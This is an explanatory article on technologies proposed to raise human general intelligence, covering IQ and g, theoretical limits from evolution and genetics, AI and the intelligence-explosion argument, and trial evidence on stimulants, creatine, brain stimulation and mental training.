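# Intelligence-enhancing technologies and when they are expected before 2050

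## What counts as raising general intelligence, and the technologies proposed

Intelligence enhancement, also called intelligence amplification, means making people better at reasoning, learning and solving problems. Proposed methods include drugs, electrical brain stimulation, brain implants, the selection or editing of genes, and a computer model of an entire brain. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also included, although it can also do the thinking by itself. Expected dates for these technologies differ by decades. Some of that disagreement arises because forecasters define enhancement differently, from a pill that adds a few points to a test score to people more able than anyone who has ever lived.

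### General intelligence and the IQ scale

Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, use a much-cited definition of intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. The word "general" is based on a finding by the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 compared children's results in different school subjects and found that every pair correlated positively (a correlation of 0 means no link, 1 a perfect one). Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.45. The psychologist John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and, as Deary and colleagues report, found positive correlations in all of them.

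Statisticians can extract one common component, known as *g*, from such correlations. It accounts for about 40% of the differences between people on a varied set of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to one test, and measurement error, such as when someone does better than usual on the day. Two different sets of tests give nearly the same *g*, so it does not depend much on who chose the questions. General intelligence is the ability that this component reflects, and IQ tests measure it imperfectly.

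Nobody knows what causes the correlations. Spearman proposed a single mental energy. His critic Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small processes and any two tests happened to share some of them. Enhancement might need to target only one process if that process limits all thinking, but would have to improve many at once if Thomson was right.

Interest in raising general intelligence comes largely from what it predicts. Intelligence test scores at age 11 correlate with school examination results at 16, at up to 0.8 in some studies. Deary and colleagues summarize evidence that a 15-point IQ advantage in youth is associated with a 20–25% lower risk of many illnesses and of death over the following decades. These findings compare different people, so they do not establish that raising a person's score by 15 points through some treatment would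 bring the same benefits. Deary and colleagues also add that general intelligence is far from all that matters about a mind.

The IQ scale sets the average at 100 for each age group and lets 15 points stand for one standard deviation, the usual statistical unit of spread. If scores follow the bell curve, rarity follows from arithmetic:

| Standard deviations above the mean | IQ | About one person in |
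|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 6 |
| 2 | 130 | 44 |
| 3 | 145 | 740 |
| 4 | 160 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 175 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 190 | 1 billion |
| 7 | 205 | 780 billion |

The lower rows are extrapolated. The test seller RIOT IQ, in *What does an IQ of 160 mean*, points out that the makers of the most widely used adult test calibrated it on 2,200 people, among whom the expected number with a true score of 160 or more was 0.07. That test stops at 160. According to an entry on Encyclopedia.pub, the publisher Pearson has issued extended norms for its children's test that run to 210, based partly on statistical extension. On the most cautious view, quoted in the encyclopedia article *IQ classification*, IQ only ranks people, so the step from 150 to 160 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 100 to 110. An IQ of 190 therefore means "as rare as one in a billion", and does not show how much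 more such a person could do than someone at 160.

### Four kinds of improvement

"Enhancement" can mean four different things, and people often offer evidence for one as if it were evidence for another. A treatment can restore a function lost to illness, injury or lack of sleep. It can improve one skill without improving others. It can raise general ability by a few IQ points, so that scores on different kinds of tests all rise. Or it can raise ability beyond the current human range, which is strong amplification.

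A cochlear implant restores a function by turning sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve. A deaf adult who receives one may well do better on a spoken test because she can now hear the questions. That improvement would not show that electrodes can improve the reasoning of someone who already hears.

An enormous gain in ability can still be narrow. A calculator makes its owner faster at arithmetic than any unaided human in history, but it doesn't improve their vocabulary or their ability to spot a bad argument.

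Coffee is harder to classify. For someone who slept badly, it mostly restores normal ability. It might slightly raise a rested drinker's scores on several tests at once, which would look like a rise in general ability, but it may only be producing more of the good days that count as measurement error. Telling the two apart takes a trial with rested people and a wide range of tests.

A student who passes an exam because a chatbot wrote the answers has not become more able, although her marks may rise a lot and in every subject. If she took the same exam without the chatbot, she would get her old mark. If she had spent a term arguing with the chatbot about her mistakes, she might score higher than before even without it, and that gain would be her own. An exam taken with the chatbot cannot distinguish these cases.

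Even well-studied gains are difficult to classify. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which starting school a year earlier added 5.23 IQ points, an extra year of basic schooling 2.06, and an extra year of higher education 1.20, though the paper treats the last figure as doubtful. These gains may not reflect a rise in general intelligence. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) followed 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and gave them ten different tests at 70. The statistical model that fitted best linked education directly to particular skills, with no path through *g*, the general factor in intelligence. On that evidence, schooling raises IQ scores more than it raises general intelligence.

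It is also unclear whether the Flynn effect, the twentieth century's rise in test scores, was a rise in general intelligence. Scores rose by an average of about three points a decade, or a full standard deviation over five decades. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which the gains tended to be smallest on the tests most closely tied to *g*. It compares this to a decathlete who trains for the javelin and whose total points rise for a while, even though the athlete has become a specialist. The paper's own data fit the comparison only in part. Among 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers tested between 1992 and 2016, scores on most subtests rose. Growing specialisation would imply weaker correlations between the subtests, but the correlations did not weaken. The sample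 was too small and highly selected to settle the question. Even a large rise in IQ points therefore needs closer examination before it is called a rise in general intelligence.

How far strong amplification has to raise intelligence depends on its purpose. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the forum writer tsvibt wants many people seven standard deviations above the mean, believing that nobody alive can solve the philosophical problems raised by advanced AI in the time available. tsvibt describes this view as a conviction and says the numbers in the essay's summary table are made up, but the target is explicit. In a world of eight billion people, the bell curve predicts about eight at six standard deviations or above, and none at seven.

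The starting point matters too. A treatment that added 45 IQ points would take an average person to 145, which is rare but familiar, and would take someone already at 145 to the one-in-a-billion level. Even a five-point gain in general ability, if everyone had it, would nearly triple the share of people above 145, from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 260. But it would not much raise the highest level anyone reaches. That level is what tsvibt cares about, so he dismisses drugs, brain training and good sleep.

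### The technologies

Drugs and brain stimulation act on the existing adult brain. Stimulants such as caffeine or modafinil change its chemistry for several hours, while brain stimulation passes weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull. Mental training, often listed with them, involves practising memory or reasoning tasks in the hope of far transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike the ones practised.

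A brain implant is a device with electrodes in or on the brain that reads or stimulates neurons. It is one kind of brain-computer interface; another is a cap worn on the scalp. An implant that reads a paralysed person's intention to move a cursor restores a lost ability. To enhance a healthy brain, an implant would have to give something useful back to it. tsvibt objects that programmers do not know how to write code whose output neurons could use for thinking, and is more hopeful about electrodes that connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains.

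Genetic methods mostly work before birth. In embryo selection, parents who use IVF (fertilisation outside the body) choose among their embryos by polygenic score, a sum over many genetic variants, each weighted by its statistical link to a trait. The number of embryos limits the choice. Eggs and sperm grown from stem cells in a lab could remove that limit and allow several rounds of selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo or reproductive cell, so that later generations inherit the change. Some people also propose editing the brain cells of adults, though many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by then.

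Brain emulation would replace a particular biological brain with a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. It needs at least a connectome (a map of all the neurons and the connections between them) and an account of how each neuron processes its signals. A working emulation could in principle run faster than a biological brain, and its operators could copy it.

Unlike the other technologies, AI can either serve as an aid that raises what a person can do or do the work itself as a separate intelligence. The most advanced form of separate intelligence is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, although forecasters' definitions vary. A separate intelligence doesn't make anyone smarter, but it belongs in the comparison because it could solve the problems for which people want enhancement, and could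 do so before enhancement does.

### Where the idea came from

Both roles go back to the first decade or so of computing. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) began by observing that few people have an IQ above 150 and nobody has one above 200. He thought waiting for a new Archimedes was as misdirected as a Roman plan to breed stronger slaves. Engines had multiplied muscle power, and something might do the same for intellect. A workman who supplies a tenth of a horsepower can command a thousand, and the same ten-thousandfold increase would give a brain-worker "an I.Q of a million". The figure means nothing as a measurement, since IQ compares people with other people, but the mechanism is interesting.

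Ashby held that solving a problem means selecting a right answer from many possible ones. Suppose a man knows two plumbers and chooses Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits (2^15.6 is about 50,000). The man's small selection has led to a much larger one. In Ashby's machine, the designer specifies only the conditions a solution must meet, and the machine tries random possibilities until one meets them. Ashby called it an amplifier, but it works alone once a person has stated the goal, which makes it a precursor of AI as a separate intelligence.

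In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) described a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He expected this within years rather than generations.

Two years later the engineer Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described what such a partnership consists of. He listed four means by which people extend their native abilities: artifacts, language, methods and training. For example, a writing machine that lets an author rearrange a draft in seconds saves typing, and it also lets the author write looser first drafts and follow more complicated trains of thought, which in turn changes other work habits. Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" as long as it did not imply an attempt to raise "native human intelligence". He attributed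 the amplified intelligence to the whole system of person, tools and training. He also doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness at the time.

tsvibt disagrees with Engelbart on that last claim. tsvibt grants that search engines and text editors help, but denies that any amount of such help yields the insight of a supergenius, because nobody understands the core activity of thinking well enough to hand it over to a tool. Engelbart is measuring what a person gets done, while tsvibt is measuring what a brain can do. Engelbart's measure seems right for designing a building, which was his own example. For a problem that no living person has been able to solve with any tool, whether his measure is right depends on whether the tool can supply the missing insight. Engelbart's "clerk" of 1962, a computer that drew and calculated on request, plainly could not. Whether current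 AI can is a question about AI's abilities more than about the idea of augmentation.

### Four stages of arrival

The date when a technology "arrives" can refer to any of four events. The first is a demonstration that the method works. The second is approval by a regulator or legislature, which may happen in one country and not in another. The third is wide use, which depends on price and demand. The fourth is when enhanced adults are at work, doing what the enhancement was meant to make possible.

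For a drug, these stages could follow one another within a few years, since the people who take it are already adults. Embryo selection takes longer. IVF is routine, and tsvibt points to a published polygenic score that explains more than 12% of the differences in IQ. But if a couple chooses an embryo by such a score in December 2026, their child will be born in the autumn of 2027, turn 18 in 2045, and start independent research in 2054 at 27, a common age for finishing a doctorate. Embryo selection can therefore reasonably be called "here" if the stage meant is choosing embryos, and "decades away" if it is the resulting children doing research.

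AI can take effect without waiting for a child to grow up. As an aid, it reaches people who are already working. As a separate intelligence, it has no literal fourth stage, and the nearest equivalent is the date when AI systems do the work themselves. With any technology that begins with an embryo, the child must grow up first, so a person who is to be 22 by the end of 2050 has to be born by the end of 2028.

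## Theoretical arguments about how far human intelligence can be raised

The main argument that strong amplification is impossible is based on evolution, while the main argument that it is possible is based on the genetic differences between people alive today. There are also disputes about the physical limits of the brain and how much of intelligence is in the brain.

### The evolutionary argument

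Human ancestors became more intelligent over millions of years, presumably because the cleverer ones left more descendants. If one small change to the brain could make people much cleverer with no drawback, some ancestor would probably have been born with it, and natural selection would have spread it. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, turned this into a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. Yudkowsky expected that such enhancements would often weaken other abilities. An operation that gave more neurons to one ability would take them from neighbouring ones, and an ancestor who excelled at one thing but was slow to notice predators would have left few children.

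The argument holds only if mutation could have produced the change, the change had time to spread, and it would have been useful in the conditions in which our ancestors lived. The disadvantage, which is measured in descendants, must also be one that people today would mind. Yudkowsky never claimed that all these conditions always hold, and he called the rule a tool for engineers rather than a law of physics.

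In *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the rule into a test. For any proposed enhancement, they ask why humans have not already evolved it. A good answer removes one reason for doubt, though the enhancement may still fail for other reasons. If nobody can find an answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback.

One good answer is that conditions have changed since humans evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy (about 60% in newborns). For a forager in a bad season, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal. For someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day, the brain uses about 400, and a brain that used a quarter more would need another 100, or roughly one banana. A treatment that gave people more mental energy by increasing the brain's energy use could therefore be worthwhile now even though it would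 have done foragers more harm than good. The argument is weaker for drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Extra food could replace the energy that sleep saves, but sleep also has other functions that nobody understands well.

People also want things that do not help them have more descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is mathematical ability. Suppose a treatment improved it but made people so absorbed in their work that they had fewer children. Selection would have removed such a trait, but many people would accept the trade-off. This answer works only if someone can say what the drawback would have been, because an unidentified drawback may turn out to be an illness.

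Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the design, or may not have had time. For example, people did not evolve silicon chips in their brains because living cells cannot make them. Bostrom and Sandberg add that this explanation is enough only if evolution also had no other way to provide the same benefit. If a chip only stored more memories, we would still need to explain why people did not evolve to store more in neurons.

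Lack of time is easier to quantify. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a variant that raises the number of surviving offspring by 0.1%. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 0.1% per generation, so half the population carries the variant after about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. That is roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, so many slightly useful variants may still be spreading.

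*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) adds that reading and formal mathematics are too recent for natural selection to have done much to adapt the brain to them. It suggests that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both, perhaps by weakening the sense of smell. Such changes would improve particular skills rather than general intelligence, and the paper does not identify any.

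Given these exceptions, Algernon's law counts most against drugs that turn an existing chemical signal up or down, because a mutation could have done the same, and least against devices and genomes that combine thousands of variants at once. A blog post, *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), rejects the genetic route too. It notes that the brain was enhanced gradually over a long period in *Homo erectus*, an earlier species, and considers a further increase unlikely. But if brains stopped growing because large heads made birth dangerous and large brains needed scarce food, caesarean sections and plentiful food have weakened both constraints.

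### The argument from existing variation

Very many genetic variants affect intelligence, each of them slightly, and everyone has a mixture of favourable and unfavourable ones. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Hsu (2014) argues that a genome combining far more of the existing favourable variants than anyone has ever had would produce a person far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

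Hsu's simplified model has 10,000 variants of equal effect, with a 10% chance at each that a person carries the unfavourable form. People then carry 1,000 unfavourable variants on average, with a standard deviation of about √(0.1 × 10,000), or 32. Someone three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence carries about 900, and someone six above, where he places the mathematician John von Neumann, carries about 810. The chance of inheriting close to zero is so small that nobody does, but a genome with no unfavourable variants is possible in principle. It would be 1,000/32, or about 32 standard deviations, above the mean.

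Hsu's own figure for the ceiling is about 100 standard deviations. He simplified the calculation by ignoring how rare the unfavourable forms are, so 100 is correct only if both forms are equally common. Upbringing and chance also contribute to the spread of IQ, which lowers either figure somewhat.

The number of variants is also uncertain, because Hsu estimated it from the DNA of several thousand people and the statistical noise was larger than the signal. But even with only 1,000 variants, the ceiling would be ten standard deviations above the mean, beyond the seven that tsvibt wants.

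A more serious question is whether the effects keep adding up. They seem to among people alive today. Hsu cites IQ correlations of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and 0.38 for ordinary siblings raised apart. Ordinary siblings share half as much of their variable DNA as identical twins, and their IQ correlation is about half as large, as simple addition predicts. Hsu also explains why strongly interacting genes would still look additive. If two unfavourable variants each occur in 10% of people, only 1% carry both, so most differences between people involve one variant without the other.

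That explanation covers interactions between particular variants, but it does not rule out a general levelling off, in which each further improvement adds less once a brain has few faults left. In Hsu's model, nearly everyone who has ever taken an IQ test carries between 800 and 1,200 unfavourable variants. The effects may simply add up across that range and still level off long before the count reaches zero. How far one extrapolates therefore matters a great deal. Reaching seven standard deviations would require a genome with about 780 unfavourable variants, just outside the range people already cover. The ceiling of 32 standard deviations would require a genome with none, and no human data come close to that.

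Plant and animal breeders have gone much further. After more than 100 generations of selecting maize for high or low oil content, the two lines differed by about 32 times the original standard deviation, and the high line was still improving. Farm chickens lay nearly one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. These results make it less likely that gains in intelligence would level off early, but a working mind probably depends on more parts fitting together than a seed's oil content does. Each generation of plants or animals also had to survive and reproduce before breeders could produce the next, a check that a designed genome would lack. tsvibt wants to stop at seven standard deviations because going further would add risk for no purpose.

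Algernon's law applies here too, because the unfavourable variants that selection has not removed may have benefits elsewhere. The ε4 form of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but it also makes childhood diarrhoea less common and may protect the developing brain. If most variants that lower intelligence are like this, replacing them will damage something else. But they may instead be purely harmful, since new harmful mutations appear in every generation and selection removes those of small effect very slowly. In Hsu's data, variants linked to lower ability tended to be the rarer forms, as one would expect if selection were gradually removing them. His data were too noisy to settle the matter, but if he is right, much of the possible gain would come without harm elsewhere.

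### Skull size, energy and slow nerve fibres

Even with an excellent genome, a brain is made of cells. It must be small enough at birth for the baby's head to fit through the birth canal, run on the energy the body can get from food, and send its signals along nerve fibres.

Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, which implies that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score only about six IQ points higher on average. Part of that difference may have other causes. As brains get larger, white matter, the long fibres that connect distant regions, also takes up a growing share of their volume. It makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's.

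The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, while light in a glass fibre travels about two million times faster. tsvibt guesses that nerve fibres are about as energy-efficient as wires or optical cables but take up more room and carry less information.

People with similar skull sizes and diets already differ by many standard deviations in intelligence, so a more intelligent brain need not be much larger or use much more energy. The limits on skull size and energy supply therefore don't show that present brains are near their maximum intelligence. These limits matter more when comparing biological brains with digital minds, because a brain emulation or an AI system has no skull, and its operators can add hardware and electricity for as long as they can pay for them.

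Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers this the decisive difference. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing in many things, but never in larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system could reinvest its gains in improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". The process keeps going if each improvement makes possible a further improvement at least as large. If returns are logarithmic, it stops almost at once. With a base-10 logarithm, for example, 1,000 units of work yield 3 units of improvement, and adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the yield only to 3.001.

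Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He calls that comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and treats the size of the returns as an open problem. Enhanced people could also reinvest by inventing better enhancements, but with germline methods each round would take a human generation.

Having fewer physical limits would not make a digital mind better than people at everything. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence, and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious. On that view, standard deviations on a human scale are a poor way to describe such a system's intelligence.

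### Culture and circumstances

All the arguments so far assume that a better brain makes a more capable person. The AI researcher François Chollet disputed this in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's summary that there is no such thing as general intelligence, that the brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the current bottleneck is the environment. Someone born with Newton's brain into a band of foragers would not have invented calculus. Chollet was writing about AI, but his reasoning applies equally to enhanced people.

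The Flynn effect gives him some support, because test scores rose far too fast in the twentieth century for genetic change to explain it. Hsu attributes the rise largely to earlier deprivation. American adults in 1900 had averaged about seven years of school. Average height in Europe rose by nearly two standard deviations over a similar period, although height is highly heritable. The environment can clearly hold a whole population back. Hsu replies that once nearly everyone has decent food and schooling, most of the remaining differences in intelligence are genetic.

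Differences in ability also matter among people who share a culture. Hsu describes a study that followed children who had scored in roughly the top 1% at age 13. Those at the one-in-10,000 level later earned more doctorates, patents and tenured posts than those who had only just qualified. Some of the highest scorers may also have had better teachers or more encouragement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the brain. A cruder comparison, with chimpanzees raised in human homes, isolates it better, because they are surrounded by human culture but do not learn algebra.

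Chollet's denial that general intelligence exists does less to undermine arguments about an intelligence explosion than it seems to. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) replies that these arguments need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. The positive correlations between mental tests are enough to show that it exists in this sense.

Mind Matters (2018) quotes another of Chollet's arguments, that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed an intelligence greater than their own. But teams regularly design airliners, even though no single person has designed one from scratch. Genetic selection also doesn't require anyone to design an intelligence, since it recombines variants that already exist.

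The strongest part of Chollet's case concerns what more intelligence would achieve. Yudkowsky describes a similar possibility, without endorsing it, in which an AI as able as von Neumann accomplishes much less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. A million such AIs accomplish only a little more than one. In that world, even strong amplification of human intelligence could have disappointing results. The risk seems greatest in fields where progress has to wait for experiments, such as medicine, and smallest where it depends mostly on thinking, as in mathematics or the philosophical problems that tsvibt has in mind.

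### What the arguments imply about dates

Theory can give reasons to doubt that some enhancements will ever be possible. For example, if Algernon's law is even roughly right, a simple pill is unlikely ever to add 45 IQ points to a healthy adult without drawbacks.

The evolutionary argument is much less useful for predicting when the remaining possible enhancements will arrive, as Bostrom and colleagues' example of body fat shows. Storing fat was useful when food was scarce but is harmful now, so a treatment that reduces appetite easily passes their test. However, they wrote in 2021 that heavy investment in such treatments had brought limited success, and that their test could not explain why. Effective appetite-reducing drugs such as semaglutide have since come into wide use, but the evolutionary argument gave no reason to expect them in the 2020s rather than the 1980s or the 2050s. Bostrom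 and colleagues also write that improving on evolution becomes a more reasonable hope as technology advances, without saying how advanced it must be.

Yudkowsky writes that people would like to know when an intelligence explosion will happen but probably cannot. Hsu, however, predicted in 2014 that scientists would be able to predict cognitive ability from DNA within ten years. He based this on the falling price of reading DNA and on an estimate that the work would need data from about a million people. The argument that a genome could produce far higher cognitive ability does not depend on when reading DNA becomes less expensive.

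## Controlled trials of drugs, brain stimulation and mental training

Researchers have tested stimulant drugs, weak electric currents and memory exercises on thousands of healthy people. The average gains are small, mostly under half a standard deviation even on the tests where scores improve most. Very few of the trials measured anything close to general intelligence.

### How the trials work

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants by chance to receive either the treatment or a placebo, such as an inactive pill that looks the same. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who test them know who got which. Random assignment matters because people who choose to take a drug may already differ from those who don't. Researchers also need a placebo group because most people do better the second time they take a test, even without treatment. In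 a crossover trial, each participant takes the drug on one day and the placebo on another, so researchers can compare the same person's results on both.

Trials usually measure results by effect size, the difference between average treated and untreated scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. At 0.2, the average treated person does better than about 58% of untreated people. A trial with separate groups needs about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. A crossover trial needs about 120 in total if each person's treated and untreated scores correlate at 0.7. Most enhancement trials are far smaller, so the best evidence usually comes from meta-analyses.

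Even a large, well-run trial can be misleading if it uses only one kind of test. If a drug helps people recall a list of words, it may have improved their memory, but it may also have made them more awake or made them try harder. None of these changes would necessarily help them follow a difficult argument. To show a rise in general intelligence, researchers would have to give many different kinds of test and find gains on most of them, including the reasoning tests most strongly correlated with *g*.

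### Drugs

Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day, and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Amphetamine has been used for both. All three increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between neurons.

The most favourable review, Battleday and Brem's *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), examined studies published from 1990 to 2014. Most studies that used simple tests found that modafinil improved executive function (the control of one's own thinking, as in planning or resisting a distraction). Only half found that it improved attention, learning or memory, and a few found that it worsened creative thinking. In studies that used more complex tests, modafinil appeared to improve attention, executive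 function and learning consistently. But counting the studies that found an improvement doesn't show how large the improvement was.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the size of the drugs' effects in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* They pooled 47 studies in which rested adults, typically in their mid-twenties, took a single dose. The intervals in the table show the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well.

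| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | 95% interval | Abilities with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | Updating items held in memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| D-amphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | None |

Roberts and colleagues conclude that d-amphetamine produces no improvement, but their data don't fully support this. Its average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, and results varied so much between studies that the true effect could be zero or twice the average. The evidence against modafinil is stronger because its overall effect was reliably below 0.2, the smallest effect they had decided would be of interest.

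All these figures are probably too high, because the analysis left out 22 papers that did not report usable data, and many of those had found no effect. Older estimates were even higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of enhancement methods, cites an earlier meta-analysis that found an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate, more than three times the largest gain in the table. The 2020 analysis covered eight abilities, but reasoning was not one of them.

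*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the drugs help with harder problems. Forty people received items that each had a weight and a value, and tried to pack the most valuable selection a knapsack could carry. On hard puzzles, the obvious method of starting with the items worth most for their weight fails, so the solver has to search systematically. Each participant attended four sessions at least a week apart and took methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil or a placebo at each one.

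The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they spent on the hardest ones on placebo. The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best solution, which was about 50% of the time overall, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. All three drugs also lowered the quality of effort, which Bowman and colleagues defined as the value gained per item moved.

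Part of that fall is arithmetic, since making more moves to reach the same knapsack means gaining less per move. But people's first full knapsack on the drugs also shared fewer items with the best solution, which suggests that they were searching less systematically. People whose quality of effort was above average on placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and vice versa. The trial suggests that extra motivation is a poor substitute for a good method, but with only 40 participants and doses at the high end of normal, it doesn't show that stimulants make able people worse at their jobs.

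A possible explanation is that stimulants do much the same as a good night's sleep. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, analysed brain scans from 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. Those 337 had brain activity similar to that of children who slept longer. They also showed differences in networks involved in reward, but not in those that direct attention. Scans of five adults on and off methylphenidate gave similar results. Children with ADHD scored better if they had taken a stimulant, and children short of sleep had better school grades if they had taken one. Among well-rested children without ADHD, those who had taken a stimulant reacted faster but had no better grades or test scores.

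These children were not randomly assigned to take stimulants, so other differences between them may have affected their scores. Still, the pattern matches earlier experiments summarised by Kay and colleagues, in which people with low initial scores gained most, while high scorers gained nothing or got worse and wrongly believed they had improved. Such drugs mostly restore function, so they would do little for strong amplification.

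*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) reports a trial in which 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and a third took only placebos. Their average scores were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

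The title claims more than the trial can support. The group that took the drug before the exam beat the placebo group by about 0.36 standard deviations, which is more than the average effect of methylphenidate in the table. But with only about 25 students in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 0.9 standard deviations. Another double-blind trial, described in *Enhancement stimulants*, was large enough to detect moderate effects of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, but found none on executive function, memory or creativity.

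Creatine, a food supplement popular with athletes, is a useful comparison because it is not a stimulant. It may help cells replenish their energy, so it also fits the exception to Algernon's law for treatments that use more energy than our ancestors could spare. *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 trials with 492 participants, some of them ill. According to *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, the analysis found an effect of 0.31 on memory and none on overall cognition.

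A panel of the European Food Safety Authority rejected this analysis because it had counted the same participants several times when they took several related tests. The panel's report, *Creatine and improvement in cognitive function* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), also describes a better trial, a crossover study in which 123 healthy adults took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks. The main tests included Raven's matrices, abstract pattern puzzles often used to measure general reasoning. Creatine had no significant effect on the puzzles, on working memory or on any of eight other tasks. Stimulants need to be tested in the same way, with enough people, weeks of treatment and a real test of reasoning.

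### Stimulation through the scalp

Two methods stimulate the brain without surgery. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a weak current flows between electrodes on the scalp. Kukuła, Wiłkość-Dębczyńska and Rasmus (2025) explain in *Multisession transcranial direct current stimulation and memory-associated cognitive functions* that this current slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of neurons. The change makes neurons more or less likely to fire in response to their usual inputs, but the current is too weak to make them fire by itself. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held near the head produces brief magnetic pulses that induce currents in the brain, which can be strong enough to make neurons fire. Unlike electrodes inside the brain, neither method can target individual neurons.

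Meta-analyses of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) alone have produced conflicting results on whether it improves working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. The trials used different tasks, currents and numbers of sessions, so there may be no single effect. Many researchers now combine tDCS with mental training, hoping that making neurons more excitable will increase the gains from practice.

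Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 23 randomised trials of this combination in healthy adults. Both groups in each trial did the same training, but one received only sham stimulation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the current. Stimulation improved performance on working-memory tasks by 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32). The effect was statistically significant for the tasks people had practised, but smaller and not significant for other working-memory tasks.

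The effect of the current did not differ significantly between practised and unpractised tasks, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that it improves only what people practise. Every result in the analysis was a score on a memory task, so even a solid effect would not show whether reasoning improves.

tsvibt expects little from magnetic stimulation either. He guesses that it might remove inhibitions or jolt someone out of an unhelpful state of mind, which would bring them closer to their own best. People sometimes reach their best anyway, so he doubts that this would produce insights nobody has now.

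### Mental training and schooling

In 2008 the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues reported that practising a working-memory task raised people's scores on reasoning tests. The task was a form of the n-back, in which participants watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps increases as they improve. People with good working memory also tend to reason well, so it seemed plausible that training working memory would improve reasoning. If the result had held up, it would have demonstrated far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the one practised, and offered an inexpensive way to raise general intelligence in adults.

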